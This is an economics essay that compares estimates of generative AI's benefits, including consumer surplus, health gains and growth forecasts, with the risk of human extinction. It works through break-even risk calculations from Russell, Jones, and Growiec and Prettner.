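*What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) estimates that generative AI tools are worth $172 billion a year to American users. The study asked each user whether they would give up all such tools for a month in exchange for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. Based on the share who refused at each price, it calculated that the average user in March 2026 would have to be paid $124.50 to go without the tools for a month. The annual total is that figure multiplied by 115 million users and 12 months.

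The newest estimate, from Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, is slightly higher. It puts the surplus at $183 billion in July 2026, or about 0.6% of US GDP, up from $116 billion a year earlier. Most of the benefit goes to users rather than AI companies, whose worldwide consumer revenue in 2025 was an estimated $14.2 billion.

A minority of users account for most of the total. Half of those in the March survey would have given up AI for a month for about $11, and if every user had valued it at that amount, the annual surplus would have been only $16 billion. The average is still the right basis for a total, but it depends heavily on answers to questions about large sums. About 12% of people refused even $500, so the true figure may be higher. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that people often overstate values in surveys. The surveys also measured the compensation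 people would accept, which is usually more than they would pay.

Adding this surplus to the gains in GDP could count some benefits twice. Nearly half of the users surveyed in March used AI for work, so part of what they valued may already be counted in GDP as higher output or pay.

### What GDP leaves out and what it wrongly includes

GDP also misses most of the value of better health. If AI helps a doctor catch a cancer early, the patient may need less treatment, which lowers measured spending. The extra years of life count only through what the patient produces. GDP leaves out unpaid work at home too, so it doesn't change if a chatbot saves a parent an hour of paperwork.

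GDP can also overstate AI's benefits. Cleaning up after a cyberattack carried out with AI would add to GDP, just as rebuilding after an earthquake does. Acemoglu (2025), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, points out that some of the new tasks AI creates may be harmful, such as designing algorithms to manipulate people online. GDP includes the output of that work. It also includes the construction of data centres as they are built, whether or not they ever earn back their cost.

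GDP also doesn't show who gains, and a gain that goes mainly to wealthy shareholders adds less wellbeing than the same gain spread evenly. In the third quarter of 2026, workers received 52.7% of the output of US nonfarm businesses as pay and benefits, the lowest share since records began in 1947, though AI may not be the cause.

No study has added up all of these effects. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviews 768 studies of AI and wellbeing, and classifies 44% as positive overall and 46% as negative. Studies of income and health were mostly positive, while studies of inequality were mostly negative. Over half of the studies were conceptual and collected no data, so these shares reflect researchers' opinions more than AI's effects. The review's searches also ended in 2024, before the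 most capable coding agents were released.

### Benefits of existing systems and of riskier ones

Suppose that all of today's consumer surplus were at stake in the decision to build more powerful AI. That surplus of $183 billion a year is about $540 for each American. If a life is valued at $10 million, $540 would compensate for a yearly risk of death of roughly 1 in 19,000. If the benefit continued forever at the same level, its present value at a 5% discount rate would be twenty times as large, enough to justify a one-time risk of about 0.1%. On these figures alone, even a 1% risk of extinction would be far too high.

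People can keep today's benefits without taking the risk, so that comparison is wrong. The software in the Swedish trial only helps to read mammograms, and most warnings about extinction concern systems more capable than the chatbots and coding tools in these studies. A country that refused to build such systems could keep using the AI it already has. The existing benefits therefore belong in the baseline, and B should include only what the riskier system would add.

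Benefits that existing AI can safely provide raise the baseline, which lowers the break-even risk. If existing AI can safely provide 20 of the 100 units that advanced AI added in the earlier hypothetical example, the break-even risk falls from 10% to 8%.

Existing AI may also become more valuable as more people use it, even without new models. Between March and July 2026, the total surplus for American users rose only because more people were using AI, while the average value they placed on it fell slightly. Firms are still adapting, and Carollo and colleagues found that most were using AI lightly or not at all, so they could gain a good deal from existing tools.

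In practice, the two kinds of benefit are harder to separate. Companies often improve a product by switching to a more capable model, and sales of today's products help pay for the next generation. A ban on further development could therefore slow some safe improvements too. The cost would depend on what the ban covered. Medical software for a single task could continue under almost any rule, but a limit on general-purpose models might soon affect coding tools.

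The bottlenecks in software and science can support an argument for either a small or a large B. If people are still needed to check, test and decide, more powerful AI may add much less than its abilities suggest. If more powerful AI can do those tasks too, the bottlenecks may disappear and the gains could be far larger than any measured so far. But a system that no longer needs people to check its work or make its decisions is also closer to the kind of AI that people who warn of catastrophe are worried about.

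## How can benefits that have not been developed yet be valued?

No survey can measure the value of AI that nobody has built, so B depends on forecasts. Some forecasters estimate the monetary value of a goal, such as a comfortable income for everyone or a cure for cancer. Others project a growth rate, or describe in words what a transformed world might look like. Depending on their assumptions, the totals range from a few hundred trillion dollars to almost $200,000 trillion, so the choice of method can determine the result of the comparison.

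### A comfortable income for everyone

Russell's estimate of the value of a tenfold rise in world GDP, $13,500 trillion, is the best-known total. *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), submitted to a US Senate subcommittee, rounds it up to about $14 quadrillion ($14,000 trillion). An earlier essay, *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022), gives the full derivation.

Russell chose the 88th percentile in the United States, "somewhat arbitrarily", as a respectable standard of living. Raising everyone on Earth to that level would increase world GDP from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year, and his total is the present value of the extra $674 trillion a year.

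The sum is the value of reaching a goal, and it isn't adjusted for the probability of reaching it. Russell thinks the goal is possible because another tenfold rise in GDP per person would need only wider use of what people already know how to make, whereas the last one took 190 years and needed inventions from railways to the internet. General-purpose AI could give everyone the equivalent of an organisation of software agents and robots. He also expects land and perhaps raw materials to become relatively more expensive, and warns that companies or countries might hoard the technology.

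The $13,500 trillion figure assumes that the whole gain arrives at once. If it arrives gradually over 20 years, Russell puts its value at $6,800 trillion, about half as much. The figure also assumes that world output would otherwise stay at $76 trillion forever. If it grew by 3% a year without AI, it would reach $750 trillion in about 77 years. Counting only the gap between output with and without AI until then reduces the value of an immediate gain to about $11,600 trillion.

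On the other side, the testimony lists better healthcare, education and science as further benefits, outside the sum. Those need a different method.

### Pricing a cure before anyone has found it

Health economists often value treatments that do not exist. In *The Value of Health and Longevity*, Murphy and Topel (2006) estimated that a permanent 1% fall in cancer deaths would be worth nearly $500 billion to current and future Americans, and that a cure, "if one is feasible", would be worth about $50 trillion.

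They started from a value of $6.3 million for a statistical life and estimated the value of a year of life at each age, which peaks at more than $350,000 around age 50. Then they calculated how much a lower death rate would raise a person's chance of surviving to each later age. They multiplied each increase by the value of a year at that age, discounted the results and added them up over everyone alive or yet to be born.

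If a cure may not be possible, its value can be multiplied by the probability of success. In Murphy and Topel's example, cutting cancer deaths by 1% is worth $500 billion, so spending an extra $100 billion on cancer is worthwhile if it has a one-in-five chance of achieving that cut.

These values leave out the cost of treatment, which can be large. Murphy and Topel put the gain from longer American lives between 1970 and 2000 at $95 trillion, and the accompanying rise in medical spending at almost $35 trillion. For women in the 1990s, the extra spending exceeded the value of the added years at every age except infancy, although the comparison ignores improvements in quality of life.

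Slower ageing would be worth much more than any single cure, because ageing raises the risk of many diseases at once and a person saved from one may soon die of another. *Extracellular Matrix Dynamics as an Emerging yet Understudied Hallmark of Aging and Longevity* cites a projection that eliminating cancer would add only about 2.2 years to the average life. *The economic value of targeting aging* (Scott, Ellison and Sinclair, 2021) estimates that slowing ageing enough to add one year to life expectancy would be worth $38 trillion in the United States alone, and that adding ten years would be worth $367 trillion.

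The estimates are sensitive to how quickly the gains arrive. An earlier study valued 2.2 extra years of life at $7.1 trillion for Americans over 51. After adjusting for differences in discount rates, age groups and the value of a life, Scott and colleagues still got $21 trillion for a similar gain. They attribute the remaining difference to the earlier study's assumption that the improvement would be gradual. Such totals are also easy to misread. A recent review, *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs*, reports a 270-fold gap between the two studies, which is roughly the result of treating the $38 trillion as a yearly figure and adding it up over 50 years.

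How well the treatment works matters even more. Scott and colleagues applied their method to metformin, a cheap diabetes drug that may slow ageing. Using results from 41,204 diabetic men, they found that giving it to everyone from age 75 would often be worth as much as eradicating cancer. But if it worked only a tenth as well in people without diabetes, its value to them would fall by about 90%, and only trials can establish how well it works in them.

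Most of the value in these studies is what longer, healthier lives are worth to the people living them. *Economic impact of biomarker-based aging interventions on healthcare costs and individual value* (Felizzi, 2026) models treatments that slow ageing from age 50. In the most optimistic scenario, the treatments save up to 131,608 Swiss francs per person in healthcare costs over 40 years, but people would be willing to pay up to 3.2 million francs for them, about 24 times as much.

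### Projecting faster growth

Another approach is to forecast total output without specifying what the economy will produce. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Davidson (2021) asked whether the world economy could grow by more than 30% a year by 2100. It has grown by about 3% a year since 1900. At 30%, it would double every two or three years.

Davidson's argument starts with the past 10,000 years, when growth sped up because more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. That loop broke when people in richer countries began having fewer children. AI could restore it by doing the work of people, because an economy can turn extra output into more AI much faster than into more adults.

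Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, showed that growth could be this fast even without new ideas. In one of their models, output grows by more than 30% a year if

c ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7),

where c is the cost of an AI system that does one worker's job and s is the share of output that the economy invests. They assumed that such a system needs about as much computation as a human brain, which by one estimate performs 10^15 operations a second. Hardware that fast cost about $15,000 at the time, so an investment rate of 20% would be enough, and many countries have achieved that.

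The result depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing power. If an AI worker needed ten times as much, c would be $150,000 and the economy would have to invest its entire output. Cheaper hardware would lower both c and the required investment.

Erdil and Besiroglu think the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century are about even. They considered nine objections, including regulation, shortages of land and energy, and a preference for goods and services produced by people. None seemed decisive to them, but they warn that the forecast applies economic models to conditions in which no one has tested them.

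Such growth is also hard to convert into a dollar value for B. When output grows faster than the discount rate, each year adds more to the present value than the year before, and the total has no limit unless growth eventually slows. Suppose that world GDP grows from $111 trillion by 30% a year for ten years and then stays level. At a 5% discount rate, the gain over today's output is worth about $21,000 trillion. If the growth lasts 20 years instead, the gain is worth about $198,000 trillion. The date when growth ends therefore matters more than almost anything else in the calculation, and the models provide little information about it.

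### Benefits that would have come anyway

In the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes the possible benefits of powerful AI but does not estimate their monetary value. He suggests that it could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. He also discusses mental health, poverty, government and work.

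The essay gives neither a dollar value nor a probability, so B cannot be calculated from it alone. But the idea of compression helps define what AI would contribute. If scientists would eventually make the same discoveries without AI, its benefit is getting them decades sooner.

For example, suppose AI delivers a cure for cancer today, which Murphy and Topel value at $50 trillion. If researchers would otherwise have found it in 50 years, the later cure is worth about $9 trillion now at the 3.5% discount rate Murphy and Topel use for future generations, so AI adds about $41 trillion. If researchers would have found it in ten years, AI adds only about $15 trillion. This calculation ignores changes in population and income, but it shows why AI adds the full value of a cure only if nobody would ever have found it otherwise.

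Narrower AI might also find cures for diseases. Russell expects general-purpose AI to be worth far more than a collection of specialised systems, because it could take on any job without a new design. The linguist Emily Bender argues that developers of general systems take credit for what specialised systems achieve. Both could be right about different benefits, since a specialised program may be enough to find a drug, while Russell's tenfold rise in income depends on automating nearly all work.

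### Goods without prices and gains counted twice

In lecture slides he used in 2020, Russell compared travelling to Australia in 1800 and in 2020. He suggested that in 1800 the trip would have cost $1 billion and taken ten years, and the traveller would probably have died. In 2020 it cost $1,000 and took a day.

Valuing a million trips a year at the old price of $1 billion each gives $1,000 trillion, about nine times world GDP. That overstates the value of the improvement, because hardly anyone would have bought a trip at that price. Using the new price of $1,000 gives only $1 billion a year, which is too low because it leaves out the consumer surplus. The true value depends on how many people would travel at each price in between, which no one has observed for a product that hasn't been invented yet.

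Adding forecasts together can also count the same gain twice. The $367 trillion for slower ageing already includes fewer deaths from cancer, so a separate $50 trillion for a cure should not be added to it. Not all of the extra GDP that healthier people produce should be added either, because the value that Scott and colleagues put on a year of life includes what people earn that year.

Adding up the values of separate cures can give too low a total, because someone who no longer risks dying of a heart attack has more to gain from a cancer cure. Murphy and Topel estimate that the fall in American death rates between 1970 and 2000 raised the value of further medical progress by 18%. The safest approach is to describe one complete future, including its incomes and death rates, and value it as a whole.

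### Promises made to the US Senate

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyses six Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024, in which 21 people testified. Industry witnesses often relied on benefits that AI did not yet provide. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that AI tools might one day help to cure cancer and tackle climate change, but acknowledged that current systems could not. Some senators then dropped the qualification. Subcommittee chair Richard Blumenthal included curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Leach argues that such claims make almost any harm from AI seem worth bearing.

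The study groups passages by theme and quotes typical examples, but doesn't report how often witnesses made each kind of claim. It also shows only how they argued, not whether their forecasts were right. A company's stake in a forecast is a reason to check it, but doesn't make it false.

Leach cites Russell's $14 quadrillion figure as a sign that the industry's optimism had spread to academics, and notes that Russell gave no basis for it in the hearing. Russell did give a brief one in his written testimony. He used the figure to explain why companies would keep investing heavily in AI, and in the same testimony he warned of human extinction and called for regulation.

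An AI catastrophe and an AI-developed cure for cancer are both still hypothetical. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this about catastrophe when they describe an "evidence dilemma", in which developers have to prepare for severe harms before they have clear evidence that AI could cause them. Anyone who counts those harms in advance has no good reason to ignore benefits just because they are also in the future. Counting only the harms or only the benefits would bias the comparison.

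A better way to deal with doubtful benefits is to give them a probability too. If q is the chance that the promised benefit arrives, given that no catastrophe happens, the break-even risk becomes

qB / (qB + D).

With B at $14,000 trillion and D at $13,100 trillion, a q of 50% lowers the break-even risk from 52% to 35%.

### The largest gains come with the largest risks

The probabilities of benefit and catastrophe are also linked. Jones observes that AI seems most likely to threaten humanity's existence in the same futures in which it raises living standards most. An AI that can run laboratories, factories and governments could do enormous good but would also be hard to stop if it went wrong. If AI remains a modest office tool, people will have overestimated both its benefits and its dangers.

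Because of this link, multiplying average benefits by average risks gives the wrong answer. Suppose two futures are equally likely. In one, AI is weak, adds $260 trillion and carries no risk of extinction. In the other, it is powerful, would add $14,000 trillion and has a 60% chance of killing everyone, a loss of $13,100 trillion. The average benefit is $7,130 trillion, which gives a break-even risk of 35%. The average risk is 30%, so going ahead seems worthwhile, with an expected net gain of about $1,060 trillion.

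Calculating each future separately reverses the result. Weak AI brings a gain of $260 trillion. Powerful AI brings an expected benefit of $5,600 trillion and an expected damage of $7,860 trillion, a net loss of $2,260 trillion. The average of the two is a loss of $1,000 trillion. The first method was wrong because it spread the risk evenly across both futures, when all of the risk comes with powerful AI, where the most value would be lost.

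The link also counts against some pessimistic comparisons. A system that adds only a few percent to GDP is probably not capable enough to end humanity, so the small economic benefit and large risk of extinction that critics of AI sometimes combine are unlikely to come from the same system.

### The dollar ledger

The table below compares several values of B with the three earlier prices for extinction, which are based on world wealth, income-scaled values of life, and the American value of life applied to everyone.

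| Assumed benefit of AI | Present value | Break-even risk if extinction costs $543.5 trillion | If it costs $13,100 trillion | If it costs $82,000 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World GDP permanently 7% higher | $260 trillion | 32% | 2% | 0.3% |
| Russell's target, phased in over 20 years | $6,800 trillion | 93% | 34% | 8% |
| Russell's target, reached at once | $14,000 trillion | 96% | 52% | 15% |
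| Growth of 30% a year for 10 years | $21,000 trillion | 97% | 62% | 20% |
| Growth of 30% a year for 20 years | $198,000 trillion | 99.7% | 94% | 71% |

The first row uses a 3% discount rate and the others use 5%. At a 5% discount rate, the 7% rise in GDP would be worth only $155 trillion, and the break-even risk would be 1.2% with the middle price for extinction.

The figures in the wealth column are too high because they compare all the future income that AI might add with a damage figure that leaves out future wages.

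The middle column is more reasonable, but mainly for small risks, because its price is based on what people pay to avoid small dangers. The valuation of the larger benefits has a similar weakness, because it treats the last dollar of a tenfold rise in income as worth as much as the first. The 2% in the top row is therefore more credible than the 52% for Russell's target, although both come from the same formula.

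Part of the variation across each row comes from changing the price of a life while keeping B fixed. This makes sense for income, but the value of health gains should change with the price of a life. Scott and colleagues value ten more years of life expectancy at $292 trillion for Americans alive in 2017, or about $900,000 each, and an adult life at $11.5 million. If everyone were in the same situation, the break-even risk would be 0.9 / (0.9 + 11.5), or about 7%. Halving the price of a life would halve both values and leave the break-even risk at 7%.

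### Adding up different people's dollars

The ledger also counts a dollar as equally valuable to everyone. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, an extra $1,000 a year does about 70 times as much good for someone living on $1,000 as for someone living on $100,000. Two forms of AI with the same B could therefore improve people's lives by very different amounts.

Russell's target would transform the lives of the world's poorest people, but anyone already above the 88th percentile of American incomes would gain nothing from it and would still face the risk of extinction. Jones notes that people on low incomes would be more willing to risk their lives for a much higher standard of living, while the rich would be much less willing. A single break-even risk of 52% does not show this difference. Scaling the price of a life to income also gives an American life about six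 times the weight of the world average, so the people with the least to gain count most in the damages.

Adding the dollar gains of people who live to the dollar losses of people who die creates another problem. Cost-benefit analysis usually assumes that the winners from a project could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. If a dam floods a village, for example, the people who use the dam's electricity can pay for the villagers' new houses. Nobody can compensate people who have died, and after extinction nobody would be left to pay compensation.

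At a 40% risk, with Russell's benefit and the middle price for extinction, the expected benefit is $8,400 trillion and the expected damage is $5,240 trillion, a net gain of $3,160 trillion. But the benefit exists only if humanity survives, so it cannot compensate for the deaths if humanity does not. People might still accept the risk in advance for their own share of the gains, but those who already have the income Russell proposes would have no reason to.

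## When does extra income justify a risk of extinction?

In the dollar ledger, the last dollar of a tenfold rise in income was worth as much as the first. Dropping that assumption changes the results greatly. Suppose an American's consumption jumps tenfold and stays there, and a year of life is worth six years of today's consumption. If every dollar counts equally, AI adds nine years' worth of today's consumption to each year lived, extinction takes away six, and the break-even risk is 9 / (9 + 6), or 60%.

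Economists use risk aversion, written γ or θ, to measure how quickly extra consumption loses value. With γ = 1, known as log utility, doubling consumption halves the value of another dollar, so every doubling adds the same amount of wellbeing, as assumed earlier. With γ = 2, a doubling cuts that value to a quarter, and with γ = 3, to an eighth. Under log utility, the tenfold rise is worth only 2.3 years of today's consumption, and the break-even risk falls to 28%. With γ = 2, the rise is worth 0.9 years, and the break-even risk is 13%.

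### Jones's rule

Jones studies this trade-off in *The AI Dilemma*. In the simpler of his two models, people choose how many years to run an advanced AI. Each year of use raises consumption at a rate g and carries a probability δ of killing everyone. For simplicity, he assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once and that, if people survive, they then consume the same amount every year.

If people run the AI for T years, consumption rises from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). Let u(c) be the wellbeing from a year of consuming c, with death counting as zero. The best T is the one that maximises

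e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)).

One more year of use adds g·c·u′(c) to the survivors' yearly wellbeing, where u′(c) is the value of one more dollar. It also brings a probability δ of losing all of u(c). Dividing both amounts by c·u′(c) gives Jones's rule, which is to keep using the AI as long as

δ·v(c) ≤ g, where v(c) = u(c) / (c·u′(c)).

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Population size and the discount rate cancel because they scale the gain and the loss equally.

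Jones puts v at about 6 for the United States today, since a year of life is worth about $250,000 and the average American consumes about $40,000 a year. The rule therefore allows a yearly extinction risk of up to 1.7% (10% / 6) at 10% growth and up to 5% at 30% growth.

If γ is 1 or more, the rule doesn't let people run the AI forever, because v rises as they get richer. A rich person has a better life to lose than a poor person. Another 10% of consumption adds the same amount to both people's wellbeing under log utility, and less to the rich person's if γ is above 1. Jones uses the formula

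u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ),

or ū + ln c when γ = 1. He measures consumption as a multiple of today's American average and chooses the constant ū so that v starts at 6, whatever the value of γ.

### Forty years of growth or four and a half

If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, people should run it until v reaches 10. Under log utility, v equals 6 + ln c, so it reaches 10 when consumption is 55 times today's level. That takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ = 2, v equals 7c − 1 and reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% higher than today, which takes four and a half years.

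| Risk aversion γ | Years of AI use | Final consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 1.5 | 8.1 | 2.25 times | 8% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

Jones does not consider γ = 1.5, but his formula gives the second row.

Even under log utility, raising the yearly risk from 1% to 2% reduces the best period of AI use from 40 years to none. At 2%, the rule permits use only if v is 5 or less, and v is already 6. Jones chose both risks for illustration and calls them "completely made up".

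Under log utility, the gamble is also less attractive than the 55-fold rise in consumption suggests. Survivors' wellbeing rises from 6 to 10, but the chance of survival is only 67%, so expected wellbeing rises to 6.7, a gain of 12%. Stopping AI use after 20 years would give nearly four-fifths of that gain with an 18% risk of extinction instead of 33%. With γ = 2, using AI for the optimal length of time raises expected wellbeing by just 1.4%, which downsides that the model leaves out could easily cancel.

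The case for risking extinction is weaker if incomes would grow without AI. Jones's simple model assumes they would not, while Houlden's extension of it allows 2% growth a year when the AI is off. With γ just above 1, 10% growth under AI and a 1% yearly risk, this shortens the best period of use from 37 years to 15. In another of Houlden's cases, it changes the best choice from using the AI to not using it. The 2% matters much less when AI brings very fast growth, since it is then a small part of the total.

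People's incomes also affect how much risk they should accept, and the effect is much larger when γ is 2 than when it is 1. With γ = 2 and 10% growth, someone with half the average American consumption should accept a yearly risk of up to 4%, and someone with twice the average only 0.8%. Under log utility (γ = 1), the limits are 1.9% and 1.5%, so rich and poor people would nearly agree about AI.

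### Why infinite consumption adds so little

Jones's second model replaces the yearly danger with a single risk at launch. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year. With AI, it either grows by 10% a year or immediately becomes infinite, which Jones calls a singularity.

| Risk aversion γ | Break-even risk at 10% growth | Break-even risk with infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35% | 93% |
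| 1.5 | 10.3% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

The row for γ = 1.5 again comes from applying Jones's formula. None of these figures includes health gains, which would raise the limits considerably.

When γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling. With γ = 2, for instance, yearly wellbeing is 7 − 1/c. Today's average American has a wellbeing of 6, and even infinite consumption could raise it only to 7.

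Ordinary growth would also close part of the remaining gap. Jones discounts future wellbeing by 2% a year in total, half of it for mortality. A wellbeing of 7 in every future year is then worth 7 / 0.02, or 350. With ordinary growth, the shortfall 1/c starts at 1 and shrinks by 2% a year, so its discounted total is 1 / (0.02 + 0.02), or 25, which leaves 325. With 10% growth, the shortfall totals 1 / (0.02 + 0.10), or 8.3, which leaves 341.7. The break-even risks follow directly:

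- 10% growth: 1 − 325 / 341.7 = 4.9%
- infinite consumption: 1 − 325 / 350 = 7.1%.

Humanity would risk losing 325 units to gain at most 25. With γ = 3, the ceiling is only 6.5 and ordinary growth closes two-thirds of the discounted gap instead of half, so the limit falls to 2.6%. Giving more weight to the distant future would lower both limits, because ordinary growth would close a larger share of the discounted gap.

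In an interview with Stanford GSB Insights (2024), Jones said that 10% growth "would be just as good as a singularity", because everyone would eventually be as rich as Bill Gates. This slightly exaggerates his own figures, in which 10% growth provides two-thirds of the benefit of infinite consumption when γ = 2.

The ceiling also solves a problem with the growth forecasts, which is that the dollar value of 30% growth depended mostly on when the growth would end. With γ = 2 and Jones's other assumptions, no amount or duration of growth can justify a risk above 7.1%.

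Log utility has no ceiling, so a singularity would be worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of the economic literature assumes γ above 1. His reaction is understandable, but disliking the conclusion doesn't show how people value consumption.

### A limit of 0.28%

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach a far stricter limit with almost the same kind of model. If a transformative AI takes over the main economic and political decisions, they expect growth to approach the pace at which computing hardware has improved, historically 20–30% a year. Without a takeover, growth stays at 1.75% because human decisions hold it back.

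The main case assumes risk aversion (θ) of 1.5, a 3% discount rate and 30% growth under AI. Under these assumptions, a planner acting for everyone's benefit should build the AI only if the immediate risk of extinction is below 0.28%. Under log utility (θ = 1), the limit rises to 45%. At θ = 0.7, total wellbeing under AI is infinite, so any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable.

The planner would accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. If the AI starts out with good aims but might prove impossible to correct, which would kill everyone after 50 years, the planner would accept at most a 1.2% chance of that outcome.

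These limits are almost equivalent. In the main case, people are so close to the ceiling that every future year has nearly the same wellbeing, and only discounting makes one year count more than another. At a 3% discount rate, all the years after the 196th make up about 0.28% of the total value. The years after the 50th make up 22%, so a 1.2% chance of losing them is also a loss of nearly 0.3%. The planner will give up about 0.28% of the total value in exchange for faster growth, whether the loss comes at once or later.

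At least in the version of the model where the yearly risk has no upper limit, the planner should never accept a danger that keeps growing with consumption. Growiec and Prettner conclude that a society with realistic risk aversion would avoid transformative AI in nearly all scenarios unless it was almost completely safe.

In a February talk, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Growiec (2026) used θ = 2 as the main case and reported an even stricter limit of one in a hundred thousand. The April version of this result uses θ = 1.5, which makes the limit about 280 times higher. By comparison, lowering Jones's γ from 2 to 1.5 only about doubles his limit, from 4.9% to 10.3%.

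### Where the gap comes from

Neither paper explains this difference, but a calculation from their published formulas and tables does. The two models treat the value of life differently. Growiec and Prettner use

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ),

where C is consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive. Someone at that minimum has a wellbeing of zero, the same as someone who is dead. The starting level of C therefore determines how much better life is than death, and with it the value of a year of life.

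The log case reveals the starting level, C₀. Under log utility, the discounted total of wellbeing is ln C₀ / ρ + g / ρ², where ρ is the discount rate. Comparing 30% growth with 1.75% growth at ρ = 0.03 gives a break-even risk of

0.2825 / (0.03 × ln C₀ + 0.3).

The table gives 0.4536 for this case, so ln C₀ is 10.76 and C₀ is about 47,000. Other entries in the log part of the table give the same C₀.

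At θ = 1.5, a year of life is worth 2(√C₀ − 1) years of consumption. With C₀ at 47,000, that is about 430 years, compared with 6 in Jones's model. C₀ would have to be 16 for a year of life to be worth 6 years of consumption.

The last step is to recalculate the break-even risk with the new starting level. At θ = 1.5, the discounted total of wellbeing is

W = 2/ρ − (2/√C₀) / (ρ + g/2).

With C₀ = 16, ordinary growth gives a total of 66.67 − 12.90 = 53.76, and 30% growth gives 66.67 − 2.78 = 63.89. The break-even risk is 1 − 53.76 / 63.89, or about 16%. With C₀ = 47,000, the totals are 66.43 and 66.62, and the break-even risk falls to 0.28%. It falls because people already have more than 99% of the highest possible wellbeing, compared with 75% when C₀ = 16, so AI can add almost nothing.

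Here are the results for three levels of risk aversion, all with 30% growth and 3% discounting:

| Risk aversion θ | Value of a year of life in Growiec and Prettner's calibration | Their break-even risk | Break-even risk if a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 11 years of consumption | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 years | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 years | 0.001% | 8% |

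The published limits differ by a factor of about 40,000, while the recalculated limits differ by a factor of less than eight. Growiec and Prettner say their results are extremely sensitive to risk aversion. Most of that sensitivity comes from the value of life, which rises from 11 to 47,000 years of consumption as θ goes from 1 to 2. Jones avoids this by adjusting ū each time he changes γ.

The two models agree when they use the same value of life. Using Jones's growth and discount rates with C₀ = 16 gives 10.3%, the same as his formula gives at γ = 1.5. The recalculated 16% is higher only because it uses 30% growth instead of 10% and a slightly different discount rate.

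### Which value of life is defensible?

If a year of life were worth 430 years of consumption, it would be worth about $17 million to the average American, and a life with 40 years left would be worth nearly $700 million. People would then pay about $69,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, which is more than they consume in a year. Americans face roughly that risk of dying on the road each year, and they don't give up most of their income to avoid driving. At the usual value of $10 million per life, avoiding the same risk is worth $1,000.

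The figure also doesn't fit C, which is supposed to measure consumption as a multiple of the survival minimum. If the average American consumed 47,000 times that minimum, the minimum would be less than a dollar a year. The figure looks more like annual consumption in dollars. Jones mentions that American living standards are around 50 times those of the least developed countries. If we take the level in those countries as the survival minimum, C₀ is 50, a year of life is worth 12 years of consumption at θ = 1.5, and the break-even risk is about 9%. The true minimum is probably lower than the average in those countries, which would reduce the break-even risk somewhat, but not to anywhere near 0.28%.

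Jones's calibration has the opposite weakness. It matches the value Americans put on their lives, but implies that life is worse than death for people who consume less than a certain amount. That amount is about $2,500 a year at γ = 1.5 (one-sixteenth of average American consumption), $5,700 at γ = 2 (one-seventh) and $11,000 at γ = 3 (28%). Hundreds of millions of people live on less than $2,500 a year and plainly want to stay alive. Even for people above the threshold, the formula can value a year of life at less than a year's consumption. Jones cites the economist Sherwin Rosen's objection that this makes no sense, since people have to be alive to consume anything.

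This problem has little effect on the limits for an average American. Those limits depend on how much better than death life is today and how much further consumption could improve it, not on the shape of the curve at very low incomes. But the problem does mean that we can't use Jones's formula to work out how much risk the world's poorest people should accept. For them, the curve would need a different shape or a different starting value.

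Jones's value is the better starting point of the two by a wide margin, because it comes from choices people actually make. It may still be too low for extinction, since the choices behind the $10 million all concern one person's death in a world that carries on. In *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), Growiec and Prettner point out that people can partly insure against their own deaths by having children, but have no such insurance against extinction. Jones notes that his model treats a 10% chance of everyone dying as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people would consider the first much worse, and he accepts that this could justify lower limits on acceptable risk.

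If a year of life is worth 60 years of consumption instead of 6, the recalculated limit on extinction risk at θ = 1.5 falls from 16% to 2%. A limit of 0.28% requires a value of life about 70 times Jones's. Such a value might be right for extinction, but justifying it requires an argument about what is lost when humanity ends, which a formula for individual consumption does not provide.

### The evidence on risk aversion

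Even with a fixed value of life, γ matters a good deal. Growiec and Prettner consider values from 0.7 to 2 and prefer one above 1 because most estimates for individuals are above 1. They cite three studies that measured different things. Hall (1988) found that people hardly postpone spending when interest rates rise, which would imply a γ of 10 or more. Chetty (2006) estimated γ from how people's working hours respond to pay and got values of around 1 and no higher than about 2. Guvenen (2006) tried to explain such conflicting results by the difference between wealthy shareholders, who move their spending between years quite readily, and everyone else.

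These studies conflict partly because the standard formula uses γ alone to describe how people spread spending over time, how they feel about gambles and how quickly money loses value as they get richer. A person could be cautious about gambles and relaxed about saving, but the formula can't represent both attitudes. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge this and suggest that future work should separate the two. For a single gamble at launch, the attitude to risk matters more, so Chetty's range is more relevant. It supports a γ between 1 and 2 but doesn't show where in that range the true value lies.

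In Jones's model, a 1% rise in an average American's consumption raises the dollar value of a year of life by 1.2% under log utility and by 2.2% if γ is 2. The income-scaled price of extinction used earlier relies on the value of life rising only in proportion to income, which would require a γ of about 0.83 and keep v at 6 however rich people became. With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, people following Jones's rule would then never switch the AI off, even though leaving it on would eventually make extinction certain.

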